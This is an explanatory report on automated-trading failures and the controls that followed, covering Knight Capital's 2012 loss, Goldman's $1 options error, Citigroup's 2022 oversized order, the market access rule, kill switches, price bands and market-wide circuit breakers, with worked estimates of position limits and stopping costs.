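That Monday Knight announced a $400 million rescue by six firms, led by the investment bank Jefferies and including Getco. According to A-Team Insight's *Knight Under New Ownership Following 'Algos Gone Wild' Debacle*, the investors received 2% preferred shares, convertible into ordinary shares at $1.50 each, which would give them about 73% of the company. A sale of that size normally needs shareholder approval, but the NYSE waived the vote after Knight told it that its survival was at stake.

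The rescue kept Knight in business, but the firm agreed to merge with Getco in December 2012, and the two became KCG Holdings on 1 July 2013. Joyce resigned two days later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight brokerage exec leaves a year after trading meltdown* (2013). Under the recovery condition, Knight's window had closed sometime during those 45 minutes, when the loss became more than the firm could bear alone. The $400 million of new capital let it survive a larger loss, at the expense of its existing shareholders.

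### Goldman's one-dollar options

A year after Knight's collapse, Goldman Sachs made an options trading error that exchanges largely undid. An option is a contract that gives the holder the right to buy or sell a share at a set price. Goldman's software kept a list of options trades the bank might be willing to make and compared them with customers' orders. These entries were supposed to stay inside the bank until the software found a match. On 20 August 2013, a configuration error turned them into live orders, all priced at $1, and sent about 16,000 of them to the options exchanges in less than an hour, according to the SEC (2015).

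ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015) recounts that Goldman had switched to the new system the day before without telling the unit that monitored options trading. But Goldman had one advantage over Knight, which was that the orders went out before the market opened. Staff stopped the software from creating more orders and began cancelling those still waiting. They did not finish in time, and about 1.5 million contracts executed within minutes of the opening.

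| | Knight, August 2012 | Goldman Sachs, August 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Far too many stock orders, mostly at ordinary prices | About 16,000 options orders, all at $1 |
| Executed trades | 397 million shares | 1.5 million contracts, covering 150 million shares |
| Remedy under the exchanges' rules | Cancellation at 30% or more from the reference price | Cancellation or a price adjustment |
| Outcome | Cancellations in six stocks | Cancellations or price adjustments for "many" trades |
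| Loss | $457.6 million | About $38 million |

Goldman could have lost $500 million without the cancellations and adjustments, according to SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*. It avoided more than 90% of that possible loss, though the SEC's announcement does not give the share of trades that the exchanges cancelled or repriced. Goldman paid a $7 million penalty and settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

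The options exchanges had their own rules and could adjust prices, a remedy that hardly featured in Knight's case. But the kind of error probably mattered more. Options on different shares are worth very different amounts, so Goldman's uniform price of $1 was often obviously wrong when compared with the market. Knight's software traded the wrong quantity at prices that looked normal, and a rule that tests for wrong prices can rarely catch that. Goldman was no more careful than Knight in this respect, but its mistake happened to be in the price, which the rules covered.

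### What has changed since 2012

The 2010 amendments remained a pilot for 12 years. On 1 September 2022 the SEC approved a permanent version for one exchange, Cboe BZX, and other exchanges proposed matching changes, according to an SEC (2022) notice. The new version also limits when a firm can ask for a review during regular trading hours. Another SEC (2022) notice gives the reason: exchanges now use price bands, which stop most trades from executing too far from recent prices and so prevent many of the trades that exchanges would once have cancelled.

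FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, still had the old 10%, 5% and 3% thresholds in its rule *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* in mid-2026, but in normal market hours they apply only to trades that remain eligible for review. Exchanges are also still more willing to cancel trades caused by their own failures than those caused by their users' failures. In January 2023 the NYSE failed to hold opening auctions in some stocks and declared some of the resulting trades void on its own initiative, as Markets Media reported.

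A firm that repeated Knight's error today would probably get even fewer trades cancelled. Knight managed to have only extreme trades reversed, such as the purchases of Wizzard at four times its opening price. The price bands should now prevent most trades like those, and trades inside the bands would stand.

A firm in Knight's position today would also have less time to find the money. Knight had three business days to sell what it had bought and to buy or borrow what it had sold. Since settlement became faster in May 2024, a firm has had only until the next business day.

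## What limits and kill switches did markets adopt?

The main US rule on automated trading limits predates Knight's collapse, although some accounts credit the collapse with prompting it. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011, more than a year before the fault. Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule. The measures that followed the collapse dealt mostly with the exchanges: their power to cut off a broker, the reliability of their computers and the prices at which they let stocks trade.

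### What the market access rule requires

A broker with market access can send orders straight to an exchange. Before the SEC's market access rule, some brokers lent this access to customers such as hedge funds, whose orders reached the exchange under the broker's name without the broker checking them, a practice traders called "naked" access. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which introduced the rule, estimated that a faulty algorithm placing 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million if nobody noticed for two minutes. That is $360 million a minute, more than twice the average rate at which Knight's unwanted position later grew, so the SEC had foreseen an accident on this scale.

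The rule requires a broker's systems to automatically reject certain orders before they leave for the exchange. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), these include any order that would take the broker or one of its customers past a preset financial limit. They also include orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of bounds or they seem to duplicate earlier orders. A broker needs both checks. Suppose a trader who wants 2,000 shares at $2 enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a financial limit would treat them alike, but a price check would reject the second.

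The financial limit has to count orders as the broker sends them, whether or not they have executed. One firm asked the SEC to count only completed trades. The SEC refused, because a fast system can run up a large exposure before the first trades show up in the count. But some traders place many orders and expect only a few to execute, and counting every order in full would overstate their risk, so the SEC lets brokers discount orders by how likely they are to execute.

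Discounting orders by how often they normally execute can let a firm exceed its limit during a fault. If a firm has a limit of $10 million and a tenth of its orders normally execute, it can have $100 million of orders waiting. If a fault causes all of them to execute, the firm ends up with ten times the position it meant to allow. The SEC tells firms to keep checking their models, but a model built on data from normal days is least reliable during a fault.

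A broker that trades on several exchanges also has to keep each customer's total across them within a limit. The SEC gives the example of a customer with a $1 million limit and access to five exchanges. The broker can set a limit of $200,000 on each exchange, but it cannot raise one limit just because the customer has left another unused. This keeps the total within $1 million, but a customer who trades on only one exchange can use only $200,000 of it.

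### Which parts Knight broke

Knight lacked both automatic checks. Its router had no adequate filter for erroneous orders, and no firm-wide financial limit could block them. The SEC also found that Knight broke the rule in how it installed software, prepared for incidents and reviewed its controls.

Some of Knight's breaches involved paperwork. The rule requires a broker to describe its controls in writing, and Knight's first full draft left out its Electronic Trading Group, a major source of its orders. Reviewers had to fill in such gaps before they could judge whether the controls were adequate. The chief executive must also certify each year that the controls comply, but in March 2012 Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error, and that the chief executive and the eight senior employees who had signed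 similar statements believed Knight was complying. Correct wording would have made no difference on 1 August, because everyone who signed wrongly believed that the controls complied.

The SEC may unintentionally have encouraged that mistake. When it adopted the rule, it worried mainly about naked access, and it said that brokers trading for themselves or handling customers' orders in the traditional way might already largely comply. Knight was that sort of broker, which may help explain why its compliance staff mainly listed the controls it already had. After the collapse, Daniel Hawke, who led the SEC unit that investigated Knight, said brokers must look at each component and ask "what would happen if the component malfunctions".

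In October 2013 the SEC censured Knight, fined it $12 million and required it to hire an independent consultant to review its software and controls. The fine was less than 3% of the trading loss, so the loss gave any broker that studied the case a much stronger reason to install limits than the fine did.

### Why the existing guards missed the error

Eight weeks after the collapse, the Industry Working Group (2012), which brought together exchanges, brokers and investment firms, wrote to the SEC about what had gone wrong and what safeguards to add. It concluded that the existing safeguards were based on prices. Knight's error produced an abnormally high number of orders and trades that morning, but "prices did not dislocate significantly". As a result, the circuit breakers did not stop the trading before it did serious harm, and the clearly erroneous rule could not reverse it.

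A few days after the fault, SEC chair Mary Schapiro was more positive. In a statement quoted by CMS, she said that circuit breakers had halted stocks whose prices moved sharply and had helped to limit the impact. She gave no figures, and she was defending measures the SEC had introduced under her leadership. Still, the two accounts are compatible. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations* describes the first of these breakers, from June 2010, as a pause in trading when an S&P 500 stock moved by 10% or more within five minutes. Later versions covered other stocks, with wider triggers for many of the smaller ones. Some of the 37 stocks that moved by more than 10% while Knight dominated the trading could have triggered a breaker, but a typical stock that drifted by 4% could not have.

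The circuit breakers also did not operate until 9:45, so the router ran without them for the first 15 minutes. Each pause stopped everyone from trading one stock, which protected other investors from bad prices in it, but the router could go on buying and selling the rest. Knight needed a control that would stop all trading by a single firm.

### Peak Net Notional Exposure

The group's main proposal was a limit that each exchange would apply to each broker, based on a measure called Peak Net Notional Exposure. "Notional" refers to the dollar value of the shares. For each stock, the exchange would offset the broker's purchases against its sales, then add up what was left, counting long and short positions alike:

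$$E = \sum_i |q_i|\,p_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the net number of shares the broker has bought or sold in stock $i$, and $p_i$ is the price. In the group's example, a broker buys 100 shares of one stock at $10 and sells 40, which leaves it $600 long. It sells short 100 shares of another stock at $5 and buys back 20, which leaves it $400 short. Its exposure is $600 + $400 = $1,000.

Knight was about $3.5 billion long and $3.15 billion short. The group's measure adds the two sides, which gives $6.65 billion, about 19 times the $350 million that subtracting one from the other would give.

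However, a position limit that offsets buys against sells in the same stock can miss large losses. A faulty program that repeatedly buys 100 shares at $10.01 and sells them at $9.99 loses $2 each time. At a thousand repetitions a second, it would lose $2,000 a second, or $5.4 million in 45 minutes. Its exposure would never rise much above $1,000, which is well below any sensible position limit. A cap on losses or on the number of orders would catch this error. The group said it was still considering other measures, including triggers based on trading volume.

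Under the proposed limit, the exchange would automatically alert a broker when its exposure reached a set percentage of the limit. The broker would find out why, and could raise the limit if the trading was legitimate. If the exposure reached the limit, the exchange would disconnect the broker. It would reconnect the broker only after an authorised person there had confirmed by voice that trading should resume, and the exchange had accepted this.

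At Knight's speed, the alert would have been nearly useless. With a limit of $100 million and an alert at 75%, the router would have covered the remaining $25 million in about ten seconds at its average rate, too quickly for anyone to investigate. But the plan did not depend on an investigation, because the connection would close unless someone deliberately raised the limit. On 1 August, by contrast, the router kept trading until someone decided to stop it. The New York Stock Exchange called Knight early, but this left the decision with people who did not yet know what was wrong.

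The plan had two limitations, which the group partly acknowledged. It counted completed trades rather than orders, which made it a backstop to the brokers' own checks. Each exchange would also see only the trades on its own market, so a broker with a $100 million limit on each of ten exchanges could build up $1 billion. The group suggested studying a single control at the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation, which processes US share trades after execution. That company would first have needed faster information, because some brokers held back their trade reports until late in the day and the SEC had not yet approved a 2006 proposal to require reports almost immediately.

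### How large should Knight's limit have been?

Knight's unwanted position grew from nothing to $6.65 billion in about 45 minutes, or 2,700 seconds. The average rate was therefore

$$r = \frac{\$6.65\text{ billion}}{2{,}700\text{ s}} \approx \$2.5\text{ million per second}$$

At that rate, the $2 million limit on the 33 Account would have stopped the router in about one second, if it had blocked orders. The trading loss came to about 6.9% of the final position, and applying that percentage throughout gives a rough idea of what earlier stops would have saved:

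| Router stops after | Position | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $2.5 million | $0.2 million |
| 10 seconds | $25 million | $1.7 million |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $739 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $458 million |

The true rate varied. The faulty trading was probably still building up in the first minute, so the position at the end of that minute was probably well below $148 million. The losses in the upper rows are probably also too high, because a small position moves prices less and is cheaper to unwind.

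A firm can also set a position limit by working backwards from the loss it can bear. Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 and carried on. If it lost 6.9% of its position, a limit of about $109 million would have kept the loss to that amount. At its average pace, the router would have reached that limit in 44 seconds. A cautious firm would choose a lower limit, because the next fault might involve stocks that are harder to sell.

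It would also have to allow for delay. If a control takes $\delta$ seconds to notice that the position has reached the limit $L$ and to block further orders, the final position is roughly

$$L + r\delta$$

With a $2 million limit and a five-second delay, Knight would have ended up with about $14 million of unwanted shares, most of it from the delay. Lowering the limit further would hardly have helped. A block that relied on PMON, Knight's lagging monitoring tool, would have been slowest when most needed. The Industry Working Group recommended that brokers also use "drop copies", which are trade records sent directly by the exchange. These would show a broker its position even when its own trading system gave the wrong figures.

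A low limit costs money too, because it sometimes blocks legitimate business. A firm of Knight's size must regularly have held large positions on purpose. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) leaves the figure to each broker's reasonable judgement, but the broker should be able to explain why it chose that figure and how it meaningfully limits the firm's exposure. For Knight, a tight limit on the 33 Account might have cost less than one on the whole firm, because a large balance in that temporary account was a better sign of trouble than a large balance overall.

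### Why firms had not done this already

None of these limits was a new idea in 2012, but firms went without them partly to trade faster. Each check delays an order slightly, and a high-speed trading firm may lose a trade to a competitor that skips the check. The Chicago Fed interviewed trading firms that built their own systems and found that most applied fewer checks to some strategies than to others to save time. Some brokers advertised how quickly they could check customers' orders.

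Some brokers relied entirely on the exchange's checks, which did not necessarily stop every erroneous order. Some exchanges reported completed trades within microseconds, while others took hours or waited until the end of the day. A firm that traded through several brokers and on several exchanges might find that nobody, including the firm itself, could see its whole position.

The Chicago Fed named four controls that might have contained Knight's loss: a cap on the number of orders in a given period, a cap on the position a firm can build up in a day, a cap on losses, and a kill switch. It wanted every firm to have its own controls, but its findings also give a good reason to put some checks at the exchange, where they delay all traders equally and no firm can gain an advantage by skipping them.

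### The October 2012 roundtable

On 2 October 2012 the SEC (2012) brought technology specialists together to discuss how to prevent and respond to trading errors. Everyone on the panel about responses supported kill switches but disagreed on the design, according to *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*, a summary from SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association. Markets Media reported one proposal for a switch at the exchange that would halt a broker once its trading volume passed a set threshold.

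Schapiro asked whether an elaborate switch would make the market more complex, and whether a "blunter but simpler" tool would be better. The panellists agreed that simplicity mattered but wanted several layers and thresholds to avoid cutting off a healthy firm. Anna Ewing, Nasdaq's chief information officer, warned against treating the switch as a "big red easy button", according to BusinessTech's *Glitch kill-switches aren’t a “big red easy button”* (2012).

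The panellists also wanted time to talk to the firm before the kill switch was triggered. This is sensible for a slow fault, because the firm may have an innocent explanation. But at the average rate Knight's position grew, a five-minute conversation would have added about $740 million to it. The Industry Working Group's plan handled this better, because it let the firm explain itself before reaching the limit or after the shutdown, but did not delay the shutdown for a conversation.

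Schapiro had a point about complexity, given that Knight's fault came from an old function, a reused flag and a server left out of the update. A kill switch adds more software, with thresholds that someone has to maintain, but a position cap is fairly simple because it needs only a count of what the firm has bought and sold.

### What exchanges and regulators adopted

Flanagan (2012) reported in *Exchanges Bank on ‘Kill Switches’ to Prevent Future Trading Knightmares* that exchanges in the US and Europe were starting to build kill switches by December 2012. US exchanges have generally made them optional, whereas the Industry Working Group had proposed limits that would apply to every broker. A broker can use an exchange's tool to meet the market access rule, but SEC staff require the broker to understand how the tool works and to keep control of the settings. A broker that uses separate tools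 on several exchanges must coordinate them.

The SEC's next major rule, Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (Regulation SCI), dealt with the exchanges' own computers. Schapiro told staff to speed up work on it within days of the collapse, and the SEC adopted it in November 2014. It requires exchanges, clearing houses and certain large trading venues to test their systems, plan for failures and report serious problems to the SEC. Although the collapse helped bring about the rule, Regulation SCI does not generally cover a broker's order router, so it would not have applied to the system that failed at Knight.

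In 2023, the SEC proposed extending Regulation SCI to some very large brokers to close part of this gap. One proposed test was a 10% share of trading in US-listed stocks, about Knight's share in 2012. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, according to LexBlog's *SEC Announces Withdrawal of Proposed Rulemaking Actions* (2025). As of 2026, the market access rule is still the main US safeguard against a fault inside a broker.

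#### Price bands

Before the collapse, the SEC had also approved a pilot of the price bands that US exchanges now use, called limit up-limit down. The approval came on 31 May 2012, according to the LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report*, but the bands did not take effect until April 2013. They replaced the single-stock circuit breakers, which paused trading after a price had moved too far. The bands prevent trades outside a permitted range, and trading still pauses for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of that range.

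WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* describes the original price range as 5% either side of a recent price for stocks in the main indexes and 10% for most others, doubled around the opening and the close. The recent price is an average over the previous five minutes, so the range moves with the market. If a faulty router pushes a stock up 4% over half an hour, the average rises too, and the stock may never come near the limit.

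The exchanges' review of 2025 found no need to adjust the bands, and attention has turned to overnight trading. FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves Nasdaq Rule Change to Extend Trading to 23 Hours* reported that the SEC approved Nasdaq's plan to trade for 23 hours a day in April 2026. The SEC later approved price bands for overnight trading, which the exchanges will introduce in phases. These bands cover 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., according to FindKnowDo's *Exchanges Propose Price-Band Protections for Overnight Stock Trading*. The exchanges said in an SEC filing that they expected both the new trading hours and the bands to start on 6 December 2026. Fewer people trade at night, so a runaway program could move prices further with the same number of orders, and a broker may have fewer staff awake to stop it.

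#### The European rule

The European Union went further than the US in prescribing what a trading firm must have. Since January 2018, Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, usually called RTS 6, has required firms that use trading algorithms to have a "kill functionality" to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every market they trade on. A firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. With that information, Knight's staff might have found the cause much sooner.

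This kill function would not have affected the trades Knight had already made. Another part of RTS 6 fits Knight's fault better. It requires the system to switch off an algorithm automatically after a preset number of repeated executions, until a designated person turns it back on. Such a limit could have stopped Power Peg without anyone knowing the cause. The rule would probably have covered SMARS, because the EU's definition of algorithmic trading excludes only software that does nothing more than choose where to send an order, and SMARS also decided how to split orders.

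RTS 6 also requires firms to monitor their trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. Knight accumulated, on average, about $12 million of unwanted shares every five seconds. That is tolerable if a block follows automatically, but the position could grow many times larger if a person has to read the alert and act on it.

#### The market access rule in 2026

Some US brokers still make some of Knight's mistakes. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes firms that set their limits at unreasonable levels, and firms that excluded certain types of order from their price checks, as Knight had done with orders for the opening auction. Others let an exchange set their limits, or relied on several separate control systems without considering the total, more than a decade after SEC staff had told brokers to coordinate such systems.

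FINRA also criticises firms that raise limits during the day without proper approval, or fail to lower them again afterwards. This matters for any plan that lets a broker raise its limit after an alert, because staff under pressure may assume that the trading is legitimate. Many brokers use both "hard" blocks, which reject an order, and "soft" blocks, which hold it until an employee releases it. FINRA recommends written steps for releasing an order and a separate review of employees' reasons for doing so. A soft block on a router like Knight's could have left staff with thousands of orders a second to review, so a hard block would suit such a fault better.

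One of FINRA's recommended practices addresses the slow price drift that the bands can miss. When a router splits a large market order into child orders, the broker can compare each one with the price at the time of the first, instead of the latest price. If each purchase raises the price by 0.1%, every order looks normal against the latest price, but after about thirty orders the price has risen 3%. A broker with a 3% limit would stop there, before the price had moved by the 4% typical of the stocks in which Knight built its largest positions.

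## Have automatic stops worked, and when does stopping do harm?

Automatic stops have worked fairly well when they block orders outright, but poorly when they only show a warning that someone can click away. The evidence is thin because large errors are rare and nobody can observe what would have happened without the stop. Stopping can also do harm, mostly when one part of a system halts while the rest keeps running.

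### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

The best-known apparent success came on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) during the flash crash. Traders there buy and sell E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Staff of the SEC and the CFTC, the US futures regulator, reconstructed the day in a joint report. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote it at length in *The Flash Crash*.

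At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. The program aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, so it sold faster when other people's selling raised the volume. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the short-term traders who usually buy from sellers and resell to buyers never held more than 6,000 contracts in total, far too few to absorb a sale of that size.

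By 2:45:28 buyers' waiting orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (Duffy, 2010), given to Congress by the chairman of CME's parent company, describes a fall of 12.75 points, or just over 1%, in about half a second. Part of the fall came from stop orders, which sell once the price drops to a set level. One such order, for 150 contracts, pushed the price low enough to set off another. CME's software, which checks for this kind of chain reaction, paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. CME then reopened with an auction, as it does at the start of a trading day. The first price was 1056.75, and within three minutes the price had risen by 40 points.

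CME Group (2010) credits the pause with "ultimately leading to the market rally". The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, agreed in *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011) that the pause had "worked effectively". The explanation is plausible, since a market with almost no buyers needs time for some to arrive. But Duffy's own account seems to put the turning point slightly before the pause, with several firms buying at the low and the price already starting to rise, so the recovery might have come anyway.

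Individual shares had no such pause, and some did much worse. *“Flash Crash” on May 6, 2010* (2011) notes that Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. The comparison is poor, though, because single stocks had fewer buyers to begin with. Duffy also blamed a partial stop, in which the New York Stock Exchange slowed its own trading in certain stocks and orders went to other venues where buyers were even scarcer. CME had an interest in blaming the stock market, but the mechanism makes sense. The market-wide circuit breaker did not help either, because at that time of day only a 20% fall in the Dow Jones index would have halted trading. The index was down 9.16% at its lowest, according to the SEC.

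The pause didn't stop the program behind much of the selling either. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program kept selling until 2:51, when the market was already rising. If the pause helped, it helped by giving buyers time. This one episode shows that a five-second halt need not start a panic, but measuring how much of the recovery the pause caused would require comparing many similar falls, some with a pause and some without.

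The advisory committee doubted that five seconds would always be enough, because many high-speed firms had shut down their programs that afternoon until senior staff could review them, which takes longer. The committee suggested a second, longer pause if the first attracted no buyers. CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* now describes a two-minute pause if S&P 500 futures move more than 3.5% within an hour overnight.

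### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The fullest account is the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates UK markets.

The order screen had one field for the value of a sale and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field, and each unit was worth about $7,700. A nearby field should have displayed the true total, but its data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 instead. The field therefore displayed −58,000,000, which looked right to someone selling $58 million of shares.

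A box then appeared with 711 warnings, of which the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the UK's bank supervisor, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The trader dismissed the rest, all soft blocks, with one click. A final box showed the value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

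| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Sale the trader intended | $58 million |
| Order the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks removed | $248 billion |
| Trading system refused on arrival | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended during trading | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the order without anyone understanding what was wrong. The warnings worked only if a person doubted the order, and this person had just seen a figure that seemed to confirm it. One soft block, with a threshold of $100 million, checked the value of the whole order. It was triggered, but without price data it could not display the amount, and its message appeared as just another line in the list of warnings. A safer design would treat a missing price as a failed check and block the order.

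How well a hard block works also depends on its settings. Citigroup's London desk had a limit of $2 billion on each stock but none on the total, so an order for 349 stocks could in theory reach almost $700 billion without being blocked. Its New York desk had used a hard limit on the total since 2013. In 2022 that limit was $4 billion, nearly 70 times what the London trader intended to trade, but it would still have cancelled the entire mistaken order. Citigroup added the limit in London 11 days after the error.

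Another control suspended trading in a stock whose price had moved too far since the order arrived. Staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed the threshold afterwards. The control caught only eight orders. Citigroup restored the 5% threshold four days after the error.

The usual monitoring team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. While the bank's own sell order was executing, that desk called other traders and read the newswires to find out why the market was falling. A separate risk team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. Twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, that team sent an email about the other eight, and it followed up four hours later.

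The trader found the mistake at 9:07, about ten minutes into the selling, after seeing a large and growing short position where there should have been a long one. Cancelling took several attempts and another three and a half minutes. If Citigroup kept selling at its average pace, it sold roughly $350 million more in that time. By then, an index of European shares outside the UK had fallen to just over 4% below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million.

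The recovery window stayed open mostly because the bank's algorithm was spreading the orders over the rest of the day. In 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had accepted, though its average pace was still about two-thirds of Knight's. If it had sent everything at once, the trader would have discovered the error far too late.

The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million. Together the fines were well above Citigroup's trading loss, whereas Knight's fine was a small fraction of its loss. The PRA was harsher partly because it had been warning the bank about its trading controls since 2018. It also criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately and never following an order through all of them. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, describes the case as the regulator's first enforcement action under its algorithmic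 trading rules.

### Circuit breakers and the magnet effect

A hard block inside a firm affects only that firm's orders, but a circuit breaker stops everyone from trading, so traders may change their behaviour when they expect one. If people expect a halt at a 7% fall, those who want to sell may rush to do so at 6% and so trigger the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges and trading firms wrote at the SEC's request, describes the first market-wide halt in the US. US exchanges introduced market-wide breakers in 1988, after the October 1987 crash, and set the triggers in index points. Share prices then rose much faster than the triggers did. When the first halt came, on 27 October 1997, the first trigger, a 350-point drop in the Dow, was a fall of only 4.54%, which the market had already matched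 on 11 days since 1945.

Trading stopped for half an hour that afternoon. When it resumed, the Dow lost another 200 points in 24 minutes and hit the second trigger, which closed the market for the day. Many people concluded that the triggers were too low and too close together, and that the prospect of an early close may have added to the selling. The exchanges moved to triggers of 10%, 20% and 30%, which were too high to take effect in the flash crash.

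The present design dates from 2012. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close halts all US share trading for 15 minutes, and a 13% fall does so again. Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards. A 20% fall closes the market for the day at any hour. The 7% breaker went off four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread:

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
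| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

In March 2020 the index fell further after every halt, which is not surprising, because there was a great deal of bad news and a 15-minute break could not change it. On 6 May 2010, by contrast, prices had dropped because buyers had temporarily disappeared.

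The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market and found no sign of a magnet effect. It pointed out that on 11 March the index fell 6.07% and turned back before reaching 7%, and that on 16 March it came within a percentage point of the 13% trigger without reaching it. These are weak tests, because a magnet effect would show up as faster selling near the threshold even on days when the price stopped short. The halt on 16 March also came one second after the opening, which left no time for a rush to sell. In addition, the group was largely judging a mechanism that its own members run.

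WFE, the exchanges' international trade association, tested this more directly by using detailed records of trades and quotes to examine how people traded just before the halts. It found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading rather than rush to trade. WFE also has an interest in the answer, but its method is better.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports more mixed results after the halts. Immediately after trading resumed, prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. But trading volume rose, and people bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. The Working Group's charts show volatility subsiding soon after the reopening, so the two findings may differ only because they cover different minutes.

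The length of the halt probably matters too. Someone who wants to sell today loses little by waiting 15 minutes, but has good reason to hurry if the market is about to close until tomorrow. A magnet effect therefore seems most likely near the 20% trigger, which closes the market for the rest of the day. Nobody knows whether there is one, because the S&P 500 has not fallen that far in a day since the breaker took its present form.

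### The case against kill switches

A kill switch cuts off a single firm, and the objections to it are more practical. In October 2013, *Kill switches may lead to systemic risk, expert warns* reported industry fears that shutting down rogue algorithms could backfire.

A badly timed stop can do harm because trading firms often hold positions that cancel each other out, and the stop can leave them with only one side. The PRA describes a case at Citigroup in May 2018. A client was moving its shares over from another bank, so Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price. The exchange correctly rejected both orders because they exceeded its limit of €20 million. Staff saw only the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent it again. The first part, for 2 million shares, went through. By the time staff noticed the rejected sale, the closing auction was over, and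 Citigroup was left holding shares it had meant to sell. Its purchase had pushed the price up, and when the price fell back the next morning, the bank lost $2.7 million.

Currency traders have a similar worry. Euromoney's *Circuit breakers not the simple answer to extreme FX volatility* quotes the objection that businesses would keep acquiring foreign-currency exposures during a halt and be unable to hedge them. The article concedes that a very short halt might do little damage.

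This objection is weak for a firm in Knight's situation. Knight's long position was only about $350 million larger than its short one, so a 1% fall across the market would have cost it about $3.5 million, which the router was losing every 21 seconds. Individual stocks could have moved against Knight by more, but stopping was very unlikely to cost more than carrying on.

The usual remedy is a switch with stages, like the Industry Working Group's alert followed by a cut-off. Chicago Fed (2011) describes another option, in which the trading platform accepts only orders that reduce the firm's position, so the firm can close out its holdings while otherwise cut off. But this requires a correct record of what the firm holds, and Knight's monitoring tool was wrong that morning.

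It also requires a way to recognise a hedge. The London trader's order was meant to reduce risk, since Citigroup had taken on a long position of around $1.1 billion from a client and was selling shares against it. Checking only for a position in the same stock would have blocked a legitimate hedge, but a rule that allowed any sale would have let through an order 400 times the size of the position. The workable rule lets a firm trade against its position only up to the size of that position.

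When a broker stops, a small customer with no other broker loses service, but Knight's large customers could send their orders elsewhere. The Chicago Fed reported that TD Ameritrade, Scottrade and E-Trade all stopped sending orders to Knight for a time after the fault, so they could probably have managed without it for an hour while it found the cause.

The risk to the wider market is harder to dismiss. On the afternoon of the flash crash, many firms switched off their own programs, each for good reasons, and together they removed many of the buyers. This is the kind of simultaneous withdrawal that Min and Borch warn about. A halt that applies to everyone partly avoids this problem, because nobody has to trade in a market that others are leaving, and the reopening auction brings the orders back together. In March 2020, the opening and reopening auctions combined were about as large as ordinary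 opening auctions in January, which suggests that the halts did not drive traders away.

#### What a false alarm costs

Then there are false alarms. Suppose an alarm goes off and the firm has to choose between stopping while it investigates and carrying on. Let $p$ be the chance that the fault is real, $L$ the loss that stopping would prevent and $C$ the cost of stopping for nothing. Stopping is the better choice if $pL > (1-p)C$, or

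$$p > \frac{C}{C + L}$$

Knight's revenue in the quarter before the collapse was $289 million, or about $60,000 for every five minutes of trading. Five minutes of the fault cost roughly $50 million. On those figures, Knight should have stopped the router if there was a one-in-800 chance that the alarm was real. If annoyed customers had raised the cost of a needless stop to $5 million, a one-in-11 chance would still have justified stopping it.

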